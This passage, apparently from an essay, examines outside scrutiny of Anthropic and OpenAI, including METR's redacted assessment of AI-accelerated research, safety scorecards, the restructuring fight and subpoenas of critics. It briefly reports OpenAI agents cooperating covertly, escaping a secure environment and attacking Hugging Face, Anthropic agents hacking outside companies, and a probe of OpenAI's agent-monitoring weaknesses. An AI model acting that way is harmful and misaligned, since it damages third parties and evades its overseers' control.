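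Anthropic didn't punish METR for the criticism. In September, Amodei proposed that every leading company let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's, and named METR as an example. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive such access. Anthropic explained that it wanted to be accountable to the public but couldn't publish information that was commercially sensitive or might help malicious people.

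METR published reviews under two sets of access terms that autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on the deeper access allowed by the newer terms.

| | Review of October 20 | Assessment of November 5 |
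|---|---|---|
| What METR used | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data and interviews with staff |
| Anthropic's power over the text | Could veto publication or redact any part | Could redact any non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had more power over the October review than the November one, but it cut nothing in October and far more in November. The most likely reason is that METR had seen more for the November review. An evaluator who sees how a company trains its models has far more secrets to give away than one who reads only a finished report.

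### What METR found, and what readers could check

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80 percent.

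On the same day, METR published a review of the risk report that Anthropic had released in August. The review found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR could make this judgment because it had also read a private version.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic said publicly and privately about how much AI had sped up its research. In public, the company acknowledged a considerable speedup, though "not yet by a factor of 2." In private, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration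 of 1.97. With estimates this uncertain, the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical significance, so "not yet" conveyed more confidence than Anthropic had.

The number two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious and calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the policy's early warning threshold.

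Anthropic had already told investors that it might soon reach the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On November 10, five days after METR published, it told them that it had reached the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so it did not concede that the August report was wrong. METR's work may have led to an earlier announcement, but the previous warning suggests that Anthropic would have made it anyway.

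Private access evidently does not automatically keep a group silent. METR published an unwelcome finding about a company that had given it access, and did so two weeks before that company sold shares to the public. A group without access could not have found the difference between the private and public reports.

METR gave up control over the evidence. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Someone who fears a race between AI companies could sincerely support that, although the redactions also protect Anthropic's business. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had cut material and whether METR's findings depended on it. This is much better than a silent cut, because readers at least know what kind of evidence they are missing. They still have to trust METR's interpretation of that evidence, even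 though METR acknowledged that much of it could be read in several ways.

Anthropic also kept some control over what METR could investigate. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. It did so midway through the project, when METR had reached no conclusion. METR could tell the public that Anthropic had dropped the check, but it couldn't insist on doing it.

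METR also faced the ordinary pressures on watchdogs. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. Some of its dealings with them also remain private because, as METR (2026) explained in February, its confidentiality rules cover its relationships with AI companies and its funding as well as technical secrets.

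### Whether METR is independent enough

In September, before the assessment came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR was too close to Anthropic and too small, and Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had. METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a shared research center that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they audited would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

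The harsh reviews count against the idea that these ties make METR reluctant to criticize. Anthropic's decision to drop the compute check supports the point about authority. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors or redact their findings. Anthropic's standards for evaluators bar them from owning its shares or depending on it financially, but don't address friendship.

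In May and again in November, METR found fault with Anthropic's evidence or wording but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low. Nobody knows what would happen to METR's access if it concluded that the risk was unacceptable and that Anthropic should stop.

Cotra's answer to doubts about evaluators is to publish as much of the evidence as possible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote that if evaluators published only a verdict, outsiders could hardly tell a good investigation from a lenient one. If they also published their evidence and methods, other scientists could disagree with them, and a company would gain less by choosing a lenient evaluator. The November assessment fell well short of this. METR published its analysis of benchmark scores but not most of the evidence that had persuaded it, which was more Anthropic's choice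 than METR's.

METR's investigation of OpenAI produced a more concrete result. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents, and published what they found. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected systems in use, though Bot Mutiny notes that METR hasn't verified this. Companies have a much stronger interest in fixing known security holes than in slowing down, and no outside evaluator has yet shown that private access can get them to slow down.

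In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the assessment and accepted the redactions as necessary to get it. He also endorsed Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Lawmakers could demand the full report, and anything else Anthropic knows about the speed of its progress, without needing to stay on good terms with the company.

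## The turn to open criticism after the OpenAI departures

Anthropic let METR publish criticism because the two had an agreement. By then, other critics had stopped waiting for the companies' cooperation and were grading them in public, petitioning state officials and taking part in a lawsuit. Most of this organized work began in 2024 or later, around the time several of OpenAI's best-known safety researchers left.

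### Critics who spoke earlier

People had criticized OpenAI in public for years before that. In 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its text model GPT-2 as too dangerous to release, other AI researchers accused it of seeking publicity. The next year, in MIT Technology Review, the journalist Karen Hao described OpenAI as a secretive, competitive company that no longer matched its promises of openness. Neither complaint came from effective altruists. Within and around the movement, Yudkowsky and Grace had spoken before 2023, and *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* had also appeared by then, but these were the views of individuals.

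The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was the first large AI safety nonprofit to confront the companies in its own name. In an open letter on March 22, 2023, it called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. FLI counts 31,810 signatures on the letter. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model, so the demand affected OpenAI more than any other lab. However, the signatories objected to the race between companies and didn't accuse OpenAI of breaking its word.

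The departures of 2024 therefore didn't start open criticism. They gave critics named witnesses who could describe how one company had behaved.

### The departures of 2024

Six months after OpenAI's board failed to remove Altman, the two heads of the company's Superalignment team resigned within days of each other. Their team researched how to control AI systems more capable than all of humanity combined. One of the two, Ilya Sutskever, left on good terms, at least in public, writing that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial."

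When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, he wrote that he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also complained about the computing power OpenAI had promised his team. Lawfare quotes him as saying that in recent months the team had been "struggling for compute" to do crucial research. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups.

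Leike complained about how OpenAI divided its money and attention, a criticism people could accept whether or not they thought the company should exist. He didn't ask OpenAI to stop or even slow down. He told the remaining staff that he was counting on them to change the culture, and he joined Anthropic later that month.

Fortune (2024) reported that at least eight other researchers left around the same time, including co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, told the magazine that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This is one former employee's count. A resignation also isn't a criticism in itself, and Sutskever's farewell was friendly.

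### The right to warn

On June 4, 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

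The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have little duty to tell anyone. Employees could tell the public, but confidentiality agreements stop them. Laws that protect whistleblowers don't help much because they mostly cover people who report something illegal, and building a dangerous AI system usually breaks no law. The signatories asked the companies to commit to four things:

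1. They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with pay that staff had already earned.
2. They would give staff a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a qualified independent organization.
3. They would let staff raise concerns in public, provided that trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

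The fourth demand goes furthest. The signatories accepted that employees should try an anonymous channel first if an adequate one existed, but thought employees should be free to go straight to the public until one did.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", and it set up an anonymous hotline for staff, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. The letter's second demand also covered regulators and an outside organization, so a company hotline met only part of it. Platformer expected readers to see in the letter whatever they already believed about the AI safety movement. This was easy because the signatories described no specific incident, though they could answer that their confidentiality agreements kept them from doing so.

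The first demand had the most success. OpenAI and Anthropic both dropped their standard promises not to criticize the company, and in July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as the nonprofit AIWI records. The fourth demand apparently had less success. In 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside safety group.

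Resigning with a public warning later became almost routine. Steven Adler, who left OpenAI in late 2024 after four years, wrote in a post that the race to AGI was "a very risky gamble" and that no lab had solved alignment (quoted in Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, CNN (2026) described a wave of such exits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The former head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team warned on leaving that "the world is in peril".

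### Scorecards

Comparing AI companies' safety practices means reading hundreds of pages of policies, test results and news reports. A scorecard condenses this material into grades. The grades depend on what the scorers look for and how much weight they give it, so two careful scorers can rank the same companies differently.

Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on April 30, 2024, two weeks before Sutskever and Leike resigned. He listed actions that companies should take to prevent extreme risks, sorted them into categories such as security and internal governance, and gave each company a percentage score. This made it much easier to see which companies had done what. He worked alone, and *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) described the project as "unincorporated, unfunded, not affiliated with any orgs/people".

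Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which also wants stricter controls on the companies, had many objections to Stein-Perlman's scorecard. He thought it gave too much weight to AI escaping human control and too little to people using AI to make biological weapons. He objected that Microsoft scored 1 percent for risk assessment although it had made the same promises to the White House as its rivals. He thought the security scores were the wrong way round, since Google and Microsoft had far more practice at protecting valuable data than young companies like Anthropic. He suspected that the section on alignment research favored work by effective altruists. He also questioned why companies should get so much credit for not using non-disparagement agreements. That criterion looked better less than three weeks after the launch, when the public learned about OpenAI's agreements.

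Stein-Perlman thanked him but disputed some of the facts, and rebuilt the scorecard in 2025. A reader commented on his announcement of the new version, asking what a score of 100, 50 or 37 percent was supposed to mean.

The reader had a point, because the choice of weights can change which company ranks higher. In an invented example, Company A gets 80 percent for security and 20 percent for governance, while Company B gets 50 percent for each. If security counts for 70 percent of the total, A wins by 62 to 50, but if it counts for 30 percent, B wins by 50 to 38. The individual entries are more reliable than the totals because readers can check them against a company's documents.

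FLI's AI Safety Index relies on a panel of experts instead of one person's weights. The first edition, published in late 2024, covered six companies. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, and the others got D+ or lower, according to the IEEE Spectrum article *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety*. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said the purpose was "not to shame anybody".

The fourth edition of the *AI Safety Index*, from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies. FLI's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains from documents public by June 3. They also sent each company 35 questions, and five companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew, using absolute standards and deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. FLI averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then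 averaged the six domain scores into an overall score, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
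| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Letter grades make small differences look larger than they are. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score was only 0.02 points below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

The equal weighting of the domains matters more. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI that matches or surpasses people. Losing that control is the danger that brought most of these critics into the field, but the domain counts for one-sixth of the total. A company with an A in the other five domains and an F in this one would average 3.33 and get a B+. No company has a good overall grade yet, and getting one would not mean that the experts thought the company could build superintelligence safely.

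FLI acknowledges that the companies control most of the evidence, that it has to assume their official reports are truthful, and that it often can't distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. It says it chose panelists without conflicts of interest, but several have ties to campaigns against the companies. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which opposed OpenAI's restructuring, and Stuart Russell endorsed the right-to-warn letter. These ties could bias the panel toward harshness, whereas critics of EA usually suspect leniency.

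The Index contains specific charges as well as grades. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, and FLI told Anthropic to restore its promise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the companies' voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. FLI published the Index's charges under its own name, so they count as criticism from an organization.

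### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

A charity controlled OpenAI, and the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, supervise charities. OpenAI could not ignore these officials the way a company can ignore a bad grade. When its leaders explored loosening or ending the charity's control, critics could appeal to the attorneys general, who had the power to stop them.

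Encode went to court first, asking in December 2024 to file a brief as an outside party in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It supported Musk's request that the judge halt OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on. Encode argued that if AGI might be near, the public had a strong interest in keeping it under a charity with a legal duty to put safety first. In March 2025, the judge refused to halt the restructuring. The next month, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in the same case (Fortune).

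Also in April 2025, former employees and independent experts wrote to the two attorneys general, asking them to block the plan. The Center for AI Safety's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* sets out six safeguards that the signatories feared losing:

| Safeguard at the time | What the signatories feared |
|---|---|
| The charity's mission comes before profit | Directors would have to balance the mission against shareholders' returns |
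| Attorneys general can enforce the directors' duty to the charity's mission | The public would lose this direct protection |
| Investors' returns have a cap | OpenAI might abolish the cap |
| Most of the charity's directors are independent | The new company might not keep this rule |
| The charity governs AGI once OpenAI builds it | Control would probably pass to the company and its investors |
| OpenAI will stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI, and help it | The new company might not honor the promise |

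This letter suited its readers because the signatories only had to convince an attorney general that OpenAI had made legally binding promises about a charity's assets and was about to break them. They didn't also have to argue that AI might kill everyone.

Two months later, the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, and the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, released "The OpenAI Files". Fortune (2025) reports that they billed it as the most comprehensive collection of documented concerns about OpenAI's governance, leaders and culture. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says the collection drew on hundreds of sources and accuses Altman of lying repeatedly. The two groups also listed companies that had business with OpenAI and in which they believed Altman had invested,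 such as Reddit, Stripe and the energy company Helion. Anybody could check such a dossier against its sources, but people collecting concerns won't gather much evidence in a company's favor.

A much broader alliance joined the criticism. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) describes Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 civil rights groups, labor advocates, foundations and other nonprofits. Its members mostly wanted to know what would happen to assets that belonged to the public. They compared the case to the 1990s, when California required nonprofit health insurers to transfer their charitable assets to independent foundations before becoming for-profit companies.

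In May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control after all, and said it had made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general. Critics complained that even the revised plan would remove five of the six safeguards. The attorneys general approved a revised plan in October, with conditions. The nonprofit now holds 26 percent of the company, worth roughly $130 billion, but all but one of its directors also sit on the company's board.

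The critics won this partial victory without being on good terms with OpenAI, but they had help that critics of other AI companies would lack. Anthropic, for example, has never been a charity, so no attorney general can hold it to a charity's promises.

### Old groups and new ones

Some of this work came from the established AI safety groups, but much of it came from groups that were new to the subject or had never been part of EA. If the established groups had changed their minds, they should have produced most of it.

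| Critic | Money | Ties to EA |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Mostly a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, who co-created Ethereum | Jaan Tallinn, a leading donor to AI safety, co-founded it |
| AI Lab Watch | None at its launch | Stein-Perlman had worked at Grace's AI Impacts and announced the project on the EA Forum |
| Encode | None from Musk, according to its general counsel | Wrote a joint letter with FLI in 2023; its founder grades companies for FLI |
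| The Midas Project | None from OpenAI's competitors, by its own account | Signs letters alongside AI safety nonprofits |
| The Tech Oversight Project | Omidyar Network and Economic Security Project at its start | None apparent |
| Eyes on OpenAI | A coalition that includes several foundations | None apparent |
| Guidelight AI Standards | Private donors | Two former OpenAI employees founded it |

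Encode came from a different movement. Revanur started it in 2020, while she was in high school, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have expanded the use of algorithms in bail decisions.

Guidelight is the newest of the seven. Steven Adler founded it with Page Hedley, a former policy adviser at OpenAI who had helped lead the campaign over the restructuring. WIRED reports that Guidelight, Encode and the Midas Project joined in a letter warning that xAI's poor safety record could affect how investors value SpaceX, the rocket company that bought xAI. Hedley considers xAI's safety record the worst.

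The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project said they had received no "support of any kind" from Musk, Anthropic, Google or any other competitor of OpenAI, according to The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* (2025). That rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, but not necessarily money from Anthropic's shareholders, who have included several of the largest donors to AI safety.

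A few older groups did start appealing to the public. Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI did so after decades of treating mass persuasion as a distraction, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. In March 2026 Soares spoke at a protest that began outside Anthropic's office. The Center for AI Safety struggled more. It hired John Sherman, a former television producer, as its director of public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the public's "proper reaction" would be to burn the labs down. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

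Open Philanthropy started none of the efforts in the table. Its staff and grantees signed letters and posted criticism as individuals, mostly in 2024. Most of the organized work came from former OpenAI employees, people with other donors, and people who had never expected anything from the companies.

### Why criticism grew when it did

Fear of starting a race had been one of the field's main reasons for avoiding public attention. According to Transformer's article, Bostrom's bestselling 2014 book *Superintelligence* alerted many people to the danger but also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. That was a reason to be wary of publicity. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the race was public and this reason no longer applied. FLI's letter, Yudkowsky's essay in Time and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction all followed within about six months.

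This explains why people warned about AI more openly in 2023, but not why they began accusing OpenAI of particular misdeeds in 2024. New evidence explains that better. Within a few days in May 2024, the public learned that OpenAI had left a safety team short of computing power and had threatened departing staff with the loss of their pay. The critical posts that Muehlhauser's colleague collected cluster around those weeks. More evidence has emerged since. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a supposedly secure environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, 2026). Anthropic's agents had also hacked outside companies.

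Insiders already knew much of what came out in 2024, but OpenAI's exit agreements had discouraged many of them from telling anyone, and their silence kept the evidence from coming out sooner.

Habryka argues that the fight over Altman's dismissal had already ruined relations with OpenAI, leaving nothing to protect. If that were the main cause, criticism should have grown against OpenAI and stayed rare against companies still on good terms with EA. Stein-Perlman's posts on the EA Forum don't fit that pattern. Within ten days in May 2024, he called DeepMind's safety framework "weak and unambitious", complained that companies weren't really using external evaluators, and suggested that the trust meant to oversee Anthropic might be powerless (Stein-Perlman). But he was one unfunded person with no relationships to protect. The break with OpenAI may matter more for large grantees, whose posts in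 Muehlhauser's collection mostly concerned OpenAI.

New money may keep the criticism going, but almost all of it came too late to have caused the turn. The exception is Buterin's gift, which made FLI independent of Open Philanthropy two years before the pause letter. FLI has since become a funder itself, paying for 30 projects that make videos and other material about AI safety (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Its application form mentions $100,000 a month. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from investors and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the committee was struggling and committees that favor AI safety had become a major source of campaign money.

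In a Politico poll that Nolan and Forlini cite, 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But in a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI. These results are compatible, since someone may believe in a distant catastrophe and care more about their job. Together they suggest that the public was receptive to complaints about the companies, but mainly to complaints other than existential risk, which mattered most to the safety groups. The policy commentator Anton Leicht worries that a popular movement would drop existential risk in favor of child safety and data centers, and would waste the experts' credibility. Groups that share this worry have a reason to stay quiet that is unrelated to protecting a company.

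Some people in the field had also concluded that the quiet approach was failing. Around 2024, 17 prominent AI safety experts answered a survey about what the community was getting wrong, and one of their most common answers was that it was too insular. One of them, Daniel Filan of METR, made much the same comparison with oil companies as Scott Alexander had, but took it as a sign that something might have gone wrong.

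### OpenAI's subpoenas

Critics of the restructuring soon found that speaking out could bring legal trouble. One Tuesday evening in August 2025, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports two subpoenas, one for Encode and one for Calvin himself.

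OpenAI wanted to know who funded Encode and whether Musk was involved. It also demanded Calvin's communications with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees about SB 53, the state's AI transparency law, which Encode had helped draft. Calvin accused OpenAI of using its dispute with Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. He said that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it. OpenAI sent Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project a nearly identical subpoena for all his group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and former employees. Johnston also denied that Musk was paying him.

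Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had sided with Musk in the lawsuit and that OpenAI wanted to find out whether a competitor was behind its critics. He said that companies routinely use sheriff's deputies to deliver subpoenas. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* gives both sides. Kwon's argument justifies asking Encode about money from Musk, since Encode had asked to be heard in Musk's case, but it is a poor reason to demand messages to lawmakers about a separate bill.

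The subpoenas could have frightened people even if OpenAI did not intend them to. Encode had three employees, according to the headline of Goldman (2025), *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*. If one of them spent a month searching old messages for OpenAI's lawyers, Encode would lose a third of its staff time that month. OpenAI also subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation, a much larger organization that belonged to Eyes on OpenAI, and nonprofit leaders told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that the requests unsettled them.

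TechCrunch reported that October that many of the nonprofit leaders it contacted would speak only anonymously, to spare their groups from retaliation. This is some of the most direct evidence of self-censorship in the dispute, because the leaders gave the reason themselves. Their fear did not depend on friendship, shared houses or grants from Open Philanthropy, since a group with no ties to OpenAI could be just as afraid of its lawyers.

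Calvin, a critic of OpenAI, had also kept quiet for about two months after the company subpoenaed him at home. In his account, which Mowshowitz reprints in *More on OpenAI's Paranoid Lawfare Against Advocates of SB 53*, Calvin explained that he hadn't wanted to distract from SB 53, so he waited to tell his story until the governor had signed it.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also criticized the subpoenas. According to The Decoder, he wrote publicly that the company's tactics didn't "seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He thought OpenAI had good reason to worry about Musk but should avoid becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

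Not every critic was penalized. PICO California, a network of religious and community organizers, belonged to the Eyes on OpenAI coalition when OpenAI's foundation awarded it $450,000. Its director told the Chronicle that the grant came with no unusual limits on advocacy and that PICO would stay in the coalition. Other nonprofits called a separate $2 million OpenAI program for research on AI's harms "grantwashing", because small grants could entangle researchers who might otherwise investigate the company.

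### The backlash of September 2026

The federal government also became a source of pressure in 2026. That September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk all called for AI development to slow down. President Trump rejected an international slowdown, and his officials criticized effective altruism. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, called its ideology "dangerous".

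A Trump political adviser's memo about effective altruism (EA) circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes the adviser's claim that EA puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The adviser named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built EA's network, pointed to Daniela's marriage to Karnofsky, and called these ties "The Anthropic knot".

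Critics within the movement cite the marriage and the shared network as a reason EA went easy on Anthropic. The adviser used the same facts to argue that EA and Anthropic were jointly spreading alarm. The White House could now put a group in the same camp as Anthropic even if that group criticized the company's safety record. This gave safety groups and Anthropic a reason to keep their distance from each other, and Anthropic had already begun to do so. Some groups could also be reluctant to attack Anthropic while the government was attacking it for taking AI risk seriously.

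No organization has publicly said that the September attacks led it to stay silent, and the public statement against Anthropic two months later shows that the attacks didn't deter everyone. The attacks may not have weakened the case for regulation either. Hashim and Irwin report that by mid-October a new federal body called the Super Intelligence Force had commissioned a report on the risks of AI and assigned Emil Michael to set up a system for reporting AI incidents.

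## Whether Anthropic is treated more gently than OpenAI

Encode went to court over OpenAI's restructuring in December 2024. The first comparable campaign against Anthropic, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, came almost two years later. In 2024, Oliver Habryka had suggested a reason for such a gap. He thought Open Philanthropy's grantees could safely attack OpenAI after the fight over Altman's dismissal, but that it was still slightly risky for them to tell Anthropic that it was harmful or should stop.

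This fits the capture account. If money and friendship restrain critics, they would be gentler on the company with closer ties to them. By 2024 the movement had lost its seats on OpenAI's board, while Open Philanthropy's main donors owned part of Anthropic, whose president was married to Open Philanthropy's co-founder. In 2025 Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, was also a member of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to oversee Anthropic. The Centre runs the EA Forum, where much of the criticism of Anthropic appears.

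One commenter on that forum warned that people in EA might go easy on Anthropic, be especially hard on OpenAI, or shape their policy proposals to suit Anthropic. The commenter wouldn't trust the movement's judgment of Asana, Moskovitz's software company, for the same reason. Another commenter in the discussion estimated that Anthropic shares held by people close to EA might be worth $5 billion to $30 billion or more. That person wanted to focus on getting the money and power used well, and cared little about what the company said about EA.

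### Worse treatment or worse conduct

Anthropic would also draw less criticism than OpenAI if it behaved better. In a made-up example, OpenAI breaks six promises and Anthropic two, and critics write 60 posts about OpenAI and 20 about Anthropic. OpenAI gets three times as much criticism, but each broken promise draws ten posts, so critics are treating the companies equally. If Anthropic's two broken promises drew only eight posts in total, its better behavior would not fully explain the gap.

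Muehlhauser's list of critical staff and grantees, which is mostly about OpenAI, gives only a total. It also comes from 2024, when OpenAI was supplying most of the bad news. A fairer test compares reactions to similar conduct:

| Explanation | Expected reaction when both companies do the same thing |
|---|---|
| Ties protect Anthropic | Gentler toward Anthropic |
| Critics sincerely trust Anthropic's leaders more | Gentler toward Anthropic |
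| Anthropic simply behaves better | The same |
| Critics expect more of Anthropic because it promised more | Harsher toward Anthropic |

### Secret exit clauses

Both companies had asked departing staff for secret promises not to criticize them, and Habryka reported Anthropic's about six weeks after Piper exposed OpenAI's. Habryka relied on private information and posted on a forum, without the leaked documents or national audience that Piper had.

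He was at least as blunt. When Anthropic said some of its agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them, he called this "a straightforward lie". Neel Nanda then confirmed that his agreement with Anthropic had explicitly forbidden him to mention that it existed. Anthropic had since released him from it.

The smaller outcry is easy to justify, since Anthropic offered extra money for silence while OpenAI threatened to take away pay that people had already earned. The six-week delay is harder to excuse, because people across the field were discussing OpenAI's clauses and the obvious next question was whether Anthropic had any. A safety group may have asked privately, but there is no public evidence that one did.

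Neither case shows what a financially dependent group would do, because Open Philanthropy had never funded Piper's section of Vox and had already stopped supporting Habryka's organization.

### Weakened promises

OpenAI's broken promise of computing power for its safety team became news when the team's head resigned and complained. Anthropic's early retreats from its commitments attracted far less attention. In a 2023 version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training. Later versions dropped the promise, and neither the company's announcements nor its list of changes mentioned the change. This account comes from a long late-2025 post that called Anthropic untrustworthy unless it changed its governance.

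Anthropic had also promised to define its tests for the next level of danger before it trained models at the current level. It dropped that promise in October 2024. The post's writer found only one person who had pointed this out publicly, a LessWrong commenter with no connection to the company. Anthropic later acknowledged the change but attributed it to the wrong version of the policy.

One comment is very little, given how many people in the field had worked on such policies. It suggests that they weren't checking Anthropic closely, whether from trust, tact or lack of time. But to show that this was favoritism, someone would have to compare every version of both companies' policies and count how many of OpenAI's deletions also went unnoticed.

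People did object when changes were easier to see. In May 2025, Anthropic decided that its security standard didn't need to cover theft by employees with any access to the systems that process its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had collaborated with Anthropic, thought this might be a significant reduction in security. His objection evidently didn't stop Redwood from getting its large grant from Coefficient Giving that November. Habryka had expected grantees to be able to make this kind of technical complaint. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which has its own money, accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of weakening their promises to pause.

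The dispute about whether Anthropic promised not to push AI forward is older. Moskovitz understood from Dario Amodei that the company had such a policy. The pseudonymous writer Gwern got a similar impression from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022, that Anthropic would build leading models for research but release only the second-best. According to the late-2025 post, so did Nishad Singh, a former executive of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX who, like Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said advanced the frontier.

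A LessWrong commenter raised Moskovitz's understanding with several Anthropic employees at a happy hour. Some of them said Anthropic had never explicitly made that commitment. The group agreed that this was "kinda weird" and moved on. About a year later the commenter wrote, "I regret that. This is an extremely big deal," and listed possible explanations, from an honest misunderstanding to a lie.

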